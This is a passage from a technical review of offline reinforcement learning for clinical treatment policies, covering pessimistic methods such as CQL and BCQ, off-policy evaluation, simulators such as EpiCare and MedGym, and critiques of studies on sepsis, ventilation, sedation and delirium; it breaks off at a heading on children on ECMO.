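The learned Q-values can't be used to choose α. A larger α lowers the values of the treatments that look best, so picking the policy with the highest estimated value would tend to select the least pessimistic setting. The remaining option is to train one policy for each candidate setting, score them all on validation patients' records and keep the one with the highest score. BCQ's threshold and the number of training rounds can be chosen in the same way. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) mentions a 2021 workflow by some of CQL's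 designers for choosing only when to stop training, but it applies only to methods that learn Q-values.

Researchers who score policies by weighted importance sampling (WIS) usually also require a minimum effective sample size (ESS), because the highest scores are often the least reliable. Sun and Tang tried eight thresholds for batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). For policies whose behaviour probabilities came from similar patients, they chose the one with the highest WIS score among those with an ESS of at least 145 on four-hour data. They set this cut-off by hand and acknowledge that it may have skewed the results. A higher cut-off admits only policies closer to the clinicians' own, so it acts as a second pessimism setting, and its choice is no more principled than that of the BCQ threshold.

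In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) required an effective sample size (ESS) of at least 10% of the validation data. Their policy decided each day whether to give a loop diuretic, which makes the kidneys excrete excess fluid. They combined batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) with a patient model that penalised uncertain states and treatments, but no version met the requirement until they also let the policy defer to the clinicians wherever the choice seemed to matter little. The final policy deferred in 36 of 60 states, and its ESS on the test set was 3,168 out of 6,805 hospital stays.

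### The optimiser's curse among settings

Choosing the highest-scoring policy from many brings back the problem that pessimism was meant to solve in choosing treatments. A policy can score highest because the validation patients whose treatment matched it happened to do well.

Sun and Tang's eight thresholds and five random starting points gave 40 policies for each time step and type of behaviour model. Suppose all 40 were exactly as good as the clinicians, with 94% survival. With an ESS of 145, each score would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 40 scores would be about 4 points too high on average. The real excess is smaller because the same patients score every policy, so the errors overlap. It still seems to have mattered, because among the policies that used similar patients to estimate the clinicians' choices, all 16 selected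 ones beat the clinicians on the validation data, but 6 had a WIS score below the clinicians' on the test data.

*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) describes a far larger search, with 69,120 models of ventilator settings trained on 1,118 intensive-care admissions. Each model gave two policies, one with a limit on sudden changes and one without, for a total of 138,240, or more than 120 per admission. Of these, 17,182 scored well under off-policy evaluation (OPE), but 44% of those did poorly when the weights in the reward changed.

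Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, found that tuning on even an unbiased estimate can lead to settings whose performance is greatly overestimated. They propose corrections to the tuning procedure.

The standard safeguard is to hold out a third group of patients from both training and selection. Their outcomes give a score free of the selection bias, as long as nobody changes the settings after seeing it. As Bastani and colleagues point out, this corrects the estimate but cannot improve a bad choice. It also leaves fewer patients for training and selection. Measurements missing from the other records are missing from the held-out records too, so any bias this causes remains.

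Splitting the data repeatedly can improve the choice of training settings. Nie and colleagues compared selection procedures on a simulated sepsis task with 1,000 patients and up to 540 candidate settings, including versions of cloning, BCQ and CQL. Choosing by WIS after a single split into training and validation halves did worst. Their procedure makes five random splits, trains every candidate on each, averages the five scores, and retrains the highest-scoring setting on all the data.

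| Procedure | True average return of the chosen policy |
|---|---|
| Two random splits | 2.40 |
| Five random splits | 6.75 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | −1.92 |
| Best available policy | 7.86 |

Five-fold cross-validation also trains each candidate five times, but it leaves only 200 patients for each score, which was too few for WIS. With 5,000 patients, the number of splits mattered less. The final retraining uses every patient, so none are left to give a trustworthy estimate of the policy's value. Lee and colleagues solved this by making ten random splits of the records from 2015 to 2018 and keeping those from 2019 for the final score. In their tests, a single split and a single definition of the patient's state could produce a policy 2.48 points worse than the clinicians, while the full procedure produced one 1.03 points better. This comparison exaggerates the typical benefit, because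 the first figure is the worst of several runs and the second comes from one final policy.

Another remedy is to rank whole policies by their lower confidence bounds. Suppose one policy has an estimated survival of 98% with an ESS of 20, and another has 96% with an ESS of 300. Their approximate 95% lower bounds are 92.9% and 94.1%, so the rule picks the second. Nie and colleagues tested a bootstrap version on the sepsis task, and it also chose poor policies. They suspect the bound was too conservative. The bootstrap also resampled only the validation patients, so it did not account for how much each policy would have changed with different training data.

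The scoring methods also have settings that must be chosen, such as ε for softened WIS and the network design for FQE. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with procedures that select among candidate value functions or patient models. The best new procedure gave promising results, but on a standard control task rather than patient data. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) continues work on the problem. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that both the learning method and the score typically need calibration using more than the fixed dataset, and proposes a signal from information theory to tune the method and judge its predicted value from the records alone.

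## What does pessimism gain when the true outcome can be checked by simulation?

A simulator makes off-policy evaluation unnecessary. Researchers can train a policy on a fixed set of simulated records, use it to treat thousands of new simulated patients, and count the outcomes. If they train one method with pessimism and another without it on the same records, they can see how much pessimism helped.

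*EpiCare*, a benchmark by Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, simulates long-term care, in which a doctor tries one treatment after another until the patient recovers. They presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2024.

### Sixteen hidden states and sixteen treatments

Each simulated patient is in one of 16 hidden disease states. The doctor and the learning method have access only to eight symptoms, each scored from 0 to 1. Patients in different states can have the same symptoms, and treatments also change the symptoms, which makes the states harder to tell apart.

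At each visit, the patient receives one of 16 treatments. A treatment typically cures only one or two of the states, but in those it works 80% to 100% of the time. Every state has at least one cure. A patient who isn't cured may move to another state before the next visit. Care ends with remission, after eight treatments, or with an adverse event, which happens when a symptom becomes extreme. Remission adds 100 points and an adverse event subtracts 100. Any other visit subtracts about 2 to 12 points, depending on the treatment and the symptoms.

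The program generates all these details from a random number, so a new number produces a new disease. Hargrave and colleagues used eight diseases. For comparison with the learned policies, they wrote a standard-of-care policy that stands in for a competent doctor who can't identify the hidden states. It starts with the treatment that works best on average, moves away from treatments that have worked poorly in the current patient, and avoids any that would worsen an already severe symptom.

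The training data came from a simulated sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, which randomises each patient again at every decision. The treatment with the best average result was eight times as likely to be assigned as the one with the worst, and the patient's symptoms did not affect the choice. If the average results were evenly spaced, the treatments' shares would range from about 2% to 15%. With 131,072 patients per disease, about 2,600 would start on a treatment with a 2% share. Few medical datasets combine this much data on every treatment with treatment choices that don't depend on how sick the patient is.

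### A small gain on randomised data

Hargrave and colleagues trained each method four times on each disease and tested every resulting policy on 1,000 new patients. DQN is deep Q-learning without pessimism. EDAC is a pessimistic method that uses an ensemble of Q-networks, 100 in this study.

| Policy | Average return | Remission | Adverse events per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78.0 | 95% | 20 |
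| DQN | 75.2 | 94% | 25 |
| IQL | 72.5 | 91% | 22 |
| TD3+BC | 52.3 | 80% | 31 |
| Standard of care | 39.3 | 72% | 31 |
| Cloning | 18.5 | 59% | 45 |
| AWAC | 17.1 | 55% | 36 |
| EDAC | 2.4 | 47% | 46 |
| Random treatment | −0.1 | 47% | 55 |

A policy with access to the hidden state scored 95.2. CQL beat DQN by only 2 to 4 points on each of the eight diseases, while both beat standard care by more than 35 points on average. Most of the improvement over standard care therefore came from Q-learning itself.

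CQL also caused fewer adverse events than DQN on six of the eight diseases. The average difference was 5 per 10,000 patients. Hargrave and colleagues attribute DQN's higher rate to its tendency to overestimate future rewards. On the first disease, however, DQN had 12 adverse events per 10,000 and CQL had 19. Rates also varied considerably between repeated trainings of the same method.

Even the small difference in returns may not come entirely from CQL's penalty. The best discount factor for CQL was 0, while DQN used 0.1, the lowest value tried for it. With a discount factor of 0, the training target is just the immediate reward, without the maximum over the next treatments, so an overestimate at one decision can't raise the estimates for earlier ones. Ignoring the future works in EpiCare because it is usually best to immediately try the treatment most likely to cure the patient. The test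 is therefore weak evidence of how well pessimism stops errors from building up over a long stay.

The large treatment effects also help DQN. If one treatment cures a state at least 80% of the time and most others never do, an error of a few percentage points rarely changes which treatment looks best. In sepsis, where reasonable doses may have similar effects, the same error could easily change the choice.

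EDAC's poor score isn't strong evidence against ensembles, because Hargrave and colleagues had to adapt EDAC and TD3+BC from continuous actions to a list of 16 treatments, which may have lowered both methods' scores. They did not test BCQ, SPIBB or a lower confidence bound based on patient counts.

### The same disease with three sets of records

In a second experiment, on the first disease, Hargrave and colleagues varied the source of the records. They trained every method on data from the randomised trial, the standard-of-care policy, and a good policy that a DQN had learned by trial and error on 524,288 simulated patients.

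| Method | Randomised trial | Standard of care | Good learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 79.4 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| DQN | 77.0 | −59.6 | −32.6 |
| Cloning | 24.4 | 41.5 | 66.7 |
| IQL | 76.5 | 42.6 | 68.7 |
| TD3+BC | 71.3 | 49.5 | 9.6 |
| CQL's lead over DQN | 2.4 | 113.9 | 96.5 |
| CQL's lead over cloning | 55.0 | 12.8 | −2.8 |

With standard-of-care data, DQN scored −59.6 on this disease, far below the 8.3 for random treatment, which means that most of its patients never recovered. The standard-of-care policy always makes the same choice after the same history, so its records contain few alternatives for comparison. DQN has to estimate the value of the missing treatments without data, and it picks the highest estimate. It may therefore repeat one overrated treatment until the eight visits end, whereas random treatment varies from visit to visit and often reaches a cure by chance.

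CQL's penalty prevented this collapse, and its advantage over DQN grew from about 2 points to more than 110. Pessimism therefore helped most, compared with ordinary Q-learning, when the records covered few alternatives.

CQL can easily beat a clone of the randomised trial, because that clone learns to treat patients almost at random. A clone of a good policy is already good, and it scored 66.7, slightly above CQL's 63.9 and slightly below IQL's 68.7. When the recorded decisions are good and vary little, a pessimistic method can avoid a disaster and still do no better than imitation.

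The standard-of-care data are the closest of the three datasets to ordinary hospital records. The standard-of-care policy scored 47.8, and the clone trained to copy it scored 6.3 points less. One possible reason is that the networks received the patient's full symptom history but only the most recent treatment, while the policy also uses the results of earlier treatments. CQL beat the policy by 6.5 points and the clone by 12.8. TD3+BC was the only other method to beat the policy, by less than 2 points. IQL, which had done nearly as well as CQL on randomised data, fell about 5 points short of the policy.

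This experiment covered one invented disease, with four training runs for each result. The 114-point difference between CQL and DQN is far too large to come from chance in training, but the differences of a few points between CQL, IQL and the clone could easily change with another disease.

### How many patients are enough?

According to Hargrave and colleagues, the largest real trial of this type had 2,876 patients, about 2% of the number simulated for each disease. They therefore retrained the four best methods on smaller randomised datasets. DQN needed the fewest patients to beat standard care, at 2,048. With that many patients, it scored 52.9 on the first disease, compared with 47.8 for standard care, 38.1 for CQL, 25.5 for IQL and 15.4 for TD3+BC. TD3+BC's results varied greatly between training runs.

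With 2,048 patients, CQL's small lead over DQN had become a deficit of almost 15 points, although pessimism should help more in small samples, where chance errors are larger. On average, each treatment is the first one given to 128 of these patients, or about eight in each hidden state. But CQL's penalty depends on a treatment's share of the records, so it doesn't adapt to the smaller sample. In a randomised trial, that share also doesn't indicate which treatment suits a particular patient.

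Training for too long may also have contributed. Hargrave and colleagues found that the best stopping time for IQL was almost exactly proportional to the number of patients, and that IQL got worse if training continued past that point. The same could be true of CQL, whose penalty is the loss used for cloning. A network trained for too long on few patients could memorise the treatment each patient received and raise that treatment's Q-value, even if it was assigned purely at random.

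With fewer than 256 patients, DQN did worse than random treatment. Hargrave and colleagues attribute this to uncorrected overestimates. But none of the four methods beat standard care with so few patients, so avoiding this failure would not have produced a useful policy. The amount of data had little effect on adverse events.

More patients would probably be needed if those in the same disease state responded differently to the same treatment. In a separate test, Hargrave and colleagues varied each patient's chance of remission, movement between states, symptoms and threshold for an adverse event. CQL's average return fell from 77.4 to 60.5. They report this test only for CQL, so it doesn't show whether pessimism helps when patients differ in these ways.

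### Off-policy scores against true returns

Because the simulator provides true returns, Hargrave and colleagues could also check how accurately off-policy evaluation estimated them. They applied it to the policies trained on the randomised data, using another 131,072 patients for each disease. The table gives the root-mean-square error in points of return. This measures the typical error, with extra weight on large errors.

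| Scoring method | Cloning | CQL | DQN | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 2.3 | 37.7 | 35.4 | 37.1 |
| Weighted importance sampling (WIS) | 2.3 | 10.7 | 10.9 | 35.0 |
| WIS applied to each decision's reward | 6.7 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 30.7 |
| Direct method | 12.3 | 106.4 | 93.5 | 46.9 |

The direct method predicts returns with a regression model and uses no weights. It scored every CQL and DQN policy above 100, the highest possible return. Its error was 106 for policies with a true return of about 78, so a typical estimate would be near 180. Hargrave and colleagues did not test fitted Q-evaluation (FQE).

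WIS was much more accurate, but its error of about 11 points was still nearly four times the average difference between CQL and DQN. WIS could have shown that CQL was better than standard care, which was almost 39 points behind, but not that CQL was better than DQN. WIS was no more accurate for CQL than for DQN, probably because a randomised trial has no strong common practice for a pessimistic policy to stay close to.

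Even among 131,072 patients, few match the policy's choices at every visit. If a policy's choice agrees with the random assignment once in 16 times, about 8,200 patients match on the first decision, 512 on the first two, 32 on the first three and two on the first four. The patients who match throughout are therefore mostly those who recovered quickly. Patients whom the policy would fail to cure in eight visits almost never count toward its score, which probably makes the score too high.

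The scores also ranked the policies poorly. For CQL, the correlation between WIS scores and true returns was −0.33, compared with 0.90 for cloning. CQL's average returns differed by less than 5 points from disease to disease, so there was little real variation to detect. But researchers tuning a method often have to choose between candidates that are just as close. WIS had done much better in Tang and Wiens's simulator, where the candidates ranged from barely trained networks to good ones.

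### Adding stitched patients

In *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to make up for small datasets by creating extra patient records. Their method searches a record with a low total reward and one with a high total reward for moments when the two patients had similar symptoms. It then joins the early part of the low-reward record to the later part of the high-reward one. If no two moments are similar enough, a network generates a short series of intermediate states, called a Schrödinger bridge, and two other networks fill in the treatments and rewards.

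They tested this on the eight EpiCare diseases with 1,024 patients each:

| Method | Original records | With stitching | With stitching and bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 15.8 | 35.6 | 40.1 |
| IQL | 14.8 | 33.8 | 37.0 |
| DQN | 12.8 | 33.5 | 37.3 |

Stitching with bridges added 22 to 25 points to each method, whereas CQL's lead over DQN was about 3 points with or without it. In this test, extra data mattered far more than pessimism. All three methods scored well below standard care (29.9) without stitching and above it with stitching. With the full 131,072 patients, stitching with bridges added less than 5 points. These scores can be compared only with one another, since Shin and colleagues report 54.4 for CQL on the full data and Hargrave and colleagues report 78.0.

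Not all artificial data helped. When a generative adversarial network produced whole patient records from scratch, CQL's return fell to 9.6 on the small dataset and from 54.4 to 27.6 on the full dataset.

Stitching always replaces a poor ending with a good one, a weakness that matters more for real records. Two patients with similar symptoms may be in different hidden states, so the treatment that cured one might have failed in the other. The stitched record still shows a recovery, which can make the earlier treatments look better than they were. Shin and colleagues prove that each stitched step stays close to a recorded one, but the proof assumes that the state and treatment determine what happens next. The simulated patients did benefit, so the extra data must have outweighed any bias from stitching in EpiCare. Shin and colleagues also report improvements on MIMIC-III sepsis records, but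 there they had to rely on off-policy scores and agreement with the recorded doses.

### A simulator fitted to intensive-care patients

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds its simulator from MIMIC-III sepsis records instead of inventing a disease. For each patient, it combines simplified equations of physiology with a neural network fitted to that patient's chart. The resulting model predicts six physiological measurements under three continuously adjustable treatments. The reward depends mainly on a version of the SOFA organ-failure score.

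For the offline test, Wang and colleagues first trained a separate policy for each patient by trial and error on a model of that patient. They then recorded five 96-hour stays per patient under that patient's policy, with slight random changes to the doses. After pooling the data from 100 patients, they trained one policy with each method and tested each policy on the models of ten other patients.

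| Policy | SOFA score at 96 hours | Share of time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9.34 | 79% |
| CQL | 6.98 | 84% |
| Guarded CQL | 7.06 | 90% |
| Policy that produced the data | 5.16 | 100% |

Guarded CQL adds a second penalty for combinations of state and treatment far from the centre of the recorded data. Its treatment choices were the closest to those in the records, and DQN's were the furthest. CQL's final SOFA score was more than 2 points better than DQN's, which agrees with EpiCare's result for records with little variety. The second penalty made no clear difference to the final score, given that scores varied by about a point between patients.

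None of the offline policies matched the policies that produced the data. That comparison favours the recorded policies, because each was trained and tested on the same patient's model, while the pooled policies were trained without data from the test patients. But guarded CQL still fell short, with a score of 5.82, when trained on a test patient's own simulated records. Wang and colleagues did not include a clone, which might have done well in that last test because the records came from one good policy with very little noise. With the pooled data, a clone would have had to imitate 100 different policies at once.

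Pessimism helped less in a repeat of the test with 15 training and 15 test patients. The final SOFA score was 9.77 for DQN, 9.08 for CQL and 8.87 for guarded CQL, and the ranges overlap considerably.

### What ICU-Sepsis and DTR-Bench test

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turned the AI Clinician's model of MIMIC-III into a simulator with 716 states and the usual 25 treatments. The return is the probability of survival, which is 0.88 under an optimal policy and 0.78 under both the clinicians' estimated policy and random treatment.

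Random treatment does so well because the simulator gives rare treatments the average effect of common ones. Choudhary and colleagues did this for any treatment that clinicians gave fewer than about 20 times in a given state, because they considered the data too thin to estimate its effect. A policy that recommends something no doctor would try therefore gets an ordinary result. An offline comparison on ICU-Sepsis would tend to understate the value of pessimism, since the mistake that pessimism prevents does little harm there.

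Choudhary and colleagues tested only methods that learn by trial and error, which needed between about 100,000 and 390,000 simulated patients to converge. They say nobody should use the simulator to draw conclusions about treatment. The optimum of 0.88 is no evidence that ten more patients in a hundred could survive, because it is subject to the optimiser's curse.

DTR-Bench, a 2024 platform for testing treatment policies on simulated patients, also uses fixed time steps. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, neither DTR-Bench nor ICU-Sepsis supports both learning by trial and error and learning from fixed records. Both therefore test how well a method learns to treat simulated patients, and their results have little bearing on whether pessimism helps when a method can learn only from existing records.

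### From simulated patients to real ones

These simulators don't produce a single ranking of methods that could be applied to patients. On one EpiCare disease, CQL came first with 131,072 randomised patients, DQN with 2,048, and IQL with records from a good policy. The ranking depended on how the recorded decisions were made and how many patients there were. It could be a useful guide for a hospital only if the simulated data resembled the hospital's records in both respects.

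DQN's failure on narrow data is more likely to carry over to real records, because it occurred in two very different simulators and has a known cause. The size of the failure may differ, because EpiCare's standard-of-care policy follows one fixed rule, whereas real doctors disagree and so their records include more alternative treatments. The variety of treatments in real records should therefore be somewhere between that of EpiCare's standard-of-care data and that of its randomised trial.

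Beating standard care is also easier in EpiCare than in a hospital. Unlike real doctors, the standard-of-care policy does not diagnose which disease state a patient is in, so a method can do much better just by learning to recognise the states from their symptoms.

Hargrave and colleagues also stopped training when returns in the simulator were highest, which for CQL was much earlier than in previous work. A hospital would have to choose the stopping time with the off-policy scores that performed so poorly in the simulator test. Hargrave and colleagues expect offline methods and off-policy scores to do no better with real patients than in their results. That is plausible for the returns, since a hospital has fewer patients, messier records and no true returns to tune on. But even if every method does no better with real patients, a different method could do best.

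The harm done by a treatment with little support in the data, which pessimism is supposed to prevent, is the hardest part of a simulation to transfer to real patients. In EpiCare, a random number determines what each treatment does. In ICU-Sepsis, a rare treatment has the average effect of the common ones. MedGym relies on simplified physiology and a neural network, which has to extrapolate when a dose is unlike any in the patient's chart. Even a simulator built from real records depends on assumptions about what happens where those records are sparse, and these assumptions largely determine how much pessimism appears to gain.

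## What has been found on intensive-care and hospital records?

Researchers who have only hospital records cannot observe how new patients fare under a learned policy, so a study's comparisons matter more than its main score. The most useful comparisons are with the same method trained without pessimism and with a policy trained to imitate the clinicians' recorded decisions. Only two of eight studies on sepsis, ventilation, sedation and other hospital treatments made both.

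### Sepsis

An early study by Kaushik and colleagues (2022) compared CQL with the same network without the penalty, but did not train a behavior-cloning model. The penalty made the clearest difference in patients with SOFA scores above 15, where it brought the recommended vasopressor doses close to the physicians'. Mortality was lowest where recommended and recorded doses matched. Kaushik and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy performs well, but Gottesman and colleagues had obtained the same pattern from a random policy. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledged that their model still needed off-policy evaluation.

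More recent work starts from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which can still overvalue a rare treatment after a few lucky results. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, added a penalty for records with few close neighbours. The method, Geo-IQL, describes each record by the patient's measurements and her treatment together. It calculates *d*, the average distance to the ten most similar records, and lowers the reward accordingly:

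$$U=\max\left(0,\frac{d-\tau}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \tilde r = r-\lambda\left(2-\frac{1.5}{1+U}\right)U$$

Here τ is the distance that 30% of records fall below, σ is the median gap between a record's distance and τ, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The 30% of records with the closest neighbours keep their full reward. A record with a *U* of 1 loses 1.25λ, and one with a *U* of 3 loses 4.9λ. IQL then trains on the lowered rewards as usual. Because the records never change, the program can calculate all the penalties before training starts.

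Since τ and σ come from the same dataset, about 70% of records receive a penalty whether there are a thousand patients or a million. Like CQL's penalty, this one depends on how rare a case is relative to others, not on how many patients support an estimate. It also doesn't distinguish unusual patients from unusual treatments, so a patient with rare measurements receives a penalty even if her doctors gave the standard treatment. Wanjari proves that lowering a Q-value by a large enough multiple of the distance gives a lower bound on the true value. But the proof assumes that the Q-values for recorded cases are already nearly right, and they aren't when they rest on three patients who survived by luck.

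Wanjari tested Geo-IQL on the usual MIMIC-III sepsis task with 25 treatments, where the only comparison was plain IQL:

| Measure | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all windows | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with clinicians, last windows | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Deviation from clinicians' vasopressor doses | 0.496 | 0.572 |
| Deviation from clinicians' fluid doses | 0.020 | 0.046 |
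| Q-value of the policy's choice minus that of the clinicians' | −0.017 | +0.014 |

Over the whole stay, the extra pessimism moved doses further from the clinicians', the opposite of what Kaushik and colleagues found. Wanjari argues that the higher agreement in the last windows shows the policy is safe, but those windows include the final treatments of patients who died, which are not obviously good to repeat. Wanjari also presents the difference in Q-values as an improvement on the clinicians, but this difference comes from the networks' own values. Such values ranked policies poorly in Tang and Wiens's simulator, and here the two networks also learned from different rewards.

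Wanjari says that plain IQL collapses into behaviour cloning on the sepsis data, but trained a behaviour-cloning policy for comparison only on robot tasks. On one of the three robots, Geo-IQL beat IQL by almost 19 points, although IQL's scores there had a standard deviation of 22 across runs. Geo-IQL made little difference on the other two.

### Steroids for sepsis

In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind POLAR, used CQL to learn a policy for dosing glucocorticoids, steroids that reduce inflammation but can weaken the body's defence against infection. They trained the policy on 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 38.6% died, and tested it on 372 patients from eICU, a database that covers several hospitals. For each of up to seven days, the policy used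 17 measurements to choose among ten dose levels, from zero to more than 400 mg of hydrocortisone or its equivalent. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death. A second version added at most 0.15 a day for improvements in organ function and blood sugar.

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) gave the CQL policy a value of 1.94 and the clinicians 1.84 on MIMIC-IV. On eICU, the values were 1.82 and 1.71. The clinicians' values are impossible on the stated reward scale. With 38.6% mortality, the final rewards average 0.23, so even if every patient had earned the full 0.15 on all seven days, the average total would be only 1.28. Either the researchers used a different scale for scoring, or FQE greatly overestimated the returns. If FQE overestimated them, the difference of 0.10 between the two policies on MIMIC-IV means little.

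Zhang and colleagues also found that patients with higher expected returns survived more often. They calculated these returns for the treatment the clinicians gave, so the result shows that the model's estimates distinguish sicker patients from healthier ones, but not that its recommendations would help.

The penalty was very strong for rewards of this size. With α at 0.5, a dose with a 5% share needs an advantage of 4.75 reward units under the two-treatment formula, although survival and death are only 2 units apart. The formula is only a rough guide with ten doses, but a penalty this strong should push the policy toward the most common dose in each state.

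That might explain the study's main clinical finding. On the first day, the policy chose glucocorticoids for 55% of MIMIC-IV patients and 22% of eICU patients, while clinicians gave them to 63% and 47%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a more selective use of the drugs. But the study divides treated patients among nine dose levels and puts all untreated patients in a single level, zero. A policy that always picks the most common level will therefore often pick zero, whatever the outcomes. A clone would have shown how much of the reduction this explains, but the study included neither a clone nor a version of Q-learning without the penalty. It also excluded patients who never received a glucocorticoid.

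### Mechanical ventilation

Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) ran both comparisons in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, DeepVent, uses CQL to choose three ventilator settings: the volume of each breath, the share of oxygen in the air, and PEEP, the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out. Each setting has seven levels, which gives 343 combinations. They trained DeepVent on MIMIC-III records from the first 72 hours of ventilation, divided into four-hour windows. The state included 36 measurements but not the current ventilator settings.

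The final reward was +1 for patients who were alive after 90 days and −1 for those who had died. A second version also gave small rewards for changes in APACHE II, a severity score that rises as measurements move away from the healthy range. The printed formula rewards an increase in this score, presumably by mistake.

| Policy | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.502 |
| Clone | 0.572 |
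| CQL, final reward only | 0.729 |
| CQL, with intermediate rewards | 0.743 |

The physicians' value is the average of their recorded returns, and the other values are FQE estimates. A clone should do about as well as the doctors it copies, so its lead of 0.07 over them may partly reflect estimation error. CQL leads the clone by about 0.16 or 0.17. If the discount on later rewards is small, this amounts to about eight percentage points of survival, a very large effect for ventilator settings alone.

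The discount factor is another reason for doubt. Kondrup and colleagues trained with a factor of 0.75, so in the first window a reward at the end of 72 hours is worth less than 1% of its full size. The version with only a final reward could therefore learn almost nothing about how early settings affect survival, and the penalty should have kept those settings close to the physicians' usual ones. Most of its large estimated gain would have to come from the last few windows. The physicians' value of 0.502 also suggests that scoring used a much higher discount factor than training, unless most of the recorded periods were short.

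The comparison of settings is easier to interpret. Physicians mostly kept PEEP between 0 and 5 cmH₂O, and so did CQL. Without the penalty, the same network's choices ranged up to 15, which physicians rarely used and clinical guidelines do not support as a routine choice. Kondrup and colleagues suspect that overestimated Q-values caused this, and report that CQL reduced the overestimation. They also tested CQL on the roughly 25% of patients who started with at least one measurement in the top or bottom 1%, and report that it still performed well. This test did not look specifically at treatments that are unusual for a given patient, which are what CQL penalizes.

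Later work on ventilation has tried other ways of handling uncertainty. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (2024) combines deep Q-learning with conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to set the width of the range around a prediction. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps CQL but adds a transformer, a type of neural network that can take the patient's earlier course into account. It validates the policy on digital twins, which are computer models of patients, so the result depends, as with MedGym, on how those models respond to settings that few real patients received.

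### Sedation and pain relief

The largest of the eight studies shows how much a policy can change when only the reward differs and the pessimism stays the same. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used 47,144 intensive-care stays of 30,087 adults in MIMIC-IV. Their policies set doses of opioids and the sedatives propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine each hour. The state was a summary of the patient that a recurrent network updated with every new observation.

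Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two policies with a method that closely follows TD3+BC. One minimised only reported pain. The other also minimised deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with a death penalised ten times as heavily as the worst possible pain throughout a stay.

Both policies stayed close to the clinicians' doses on average, but they differed from each other in how they treated patients with many other illnesses. As these illnesses increased in number and severity, the pain-only policy gave more opioids and less propofol than the clinicians did, while the policy whose reward also included survival gave less opioid and more propofol. Staying close to recorded practice therefore did not prevent the choice of reward from changing the treatment of the most fragile patients.

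Romero-Hernández and Camara then measured how closely each test patient's recorded doses matched each policy. Closer agreement was associated with higher mortality for the pain-only policy (rank correlation 0.119) and lower mortality for the policy that valued survival (−0.316). Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain.

These correlations don't show that the second policy would save lives. Romero-Hernández and Camara found that clinicians' doses differed more from this policy's when patients' other illnesses were more severe. The patients whose doses matched it best therefore tended to be healthier, and would have had a lower death rate even if the doses made no difference. The researchers call the results preliminary and describe them as associations, not effects.

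The agreement measure can also make a policy seem closer to the clinicians than it is, because it divides each dose difference by the largest recorded dose of that drug, and most doses are far below that maximum. The study did not include a clone or a version without the cloning term, and it did not estimate either policy's value by off-policy evaluation.

### Preventing delirium

In an earlier study of a single sedative, two scoring methods gave contradictory results for the same policy. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, used CQL to set the dose every six hours. They trained the policy on 2,531 intensive-care admissions at a hospital in Seoul and tested it on another 274 from Salzburg. The state had 35 measurements, and doses ranged from 0 to 1.5 micrograms per kilogram per hour. The reward was −1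 for delirium and +1 at the end of a stay without it.

| Score and hospital | CQL | Clinicians | Random doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQE, Seoul | 0.390 | −0.051 | 0.137 |
| FQE, Salzburg | 0.186 | −0.436 | −0.539 |
| Importance sampling, Seoul | −0.475 | 0.283 | −0.111 |
| Importance sampling, Salzburg | 0.923 | −0.251 | −0.226 |

FQE gives the policy a higher value than the clinicians at both hospitals, but in Seoul it gives random doses a higher value too. The recorded outcomes show that its estimate for the Seoul clinicians is about a third of a point too low, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the policy's apparent lead there. Of the Seoul admissions, 810 involved delirium and 1,721 did not, so the average return was 0.36 before discounting. Discounting over an average of 17 windows brings this close to 0.28, the value from importance sampling.

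Lee and colleagues split the Seoul data into five parts and tested on each in turn. FQE's estimate of the clinicians' value ranged from −0.570 to 0.436 across the five parts, while importance sampling's ranged from 0.27 to 0.29. Differences between groups of patients can't explain FQE's range, so errors in the FQE models must have caused it.

Importance sampling works well for evaluating the clinicians but not the new policy. The effective sample size for the policy was 3.3 in Seoul and 8 in Salzburg. In Seoul, the policy's 95% interval ran from −3.2 to 1.2, although no return can exceed 1. Standard weighted importance sampling can't produce such values, so the researchers must have used a different version. They acknowledge that the effective samples are too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty.

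The policy gave about 50% less dexmedetomidine than the clinicians to patients who developed delirium, and about 40% less to the others. As in the glucocorticoid study, this could be partly because the policy chose the most common dose. The clinicians' average was at or below the usual starting dose, which suggests that patients received none in many windows. CQL's penalty has a weight of 1 in the loss formula, twice that in the glucocorticoid study, and the rewards are the same size. Again, the study included no clone and no version without the penalty to test this explanation.

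### Children on ECMO

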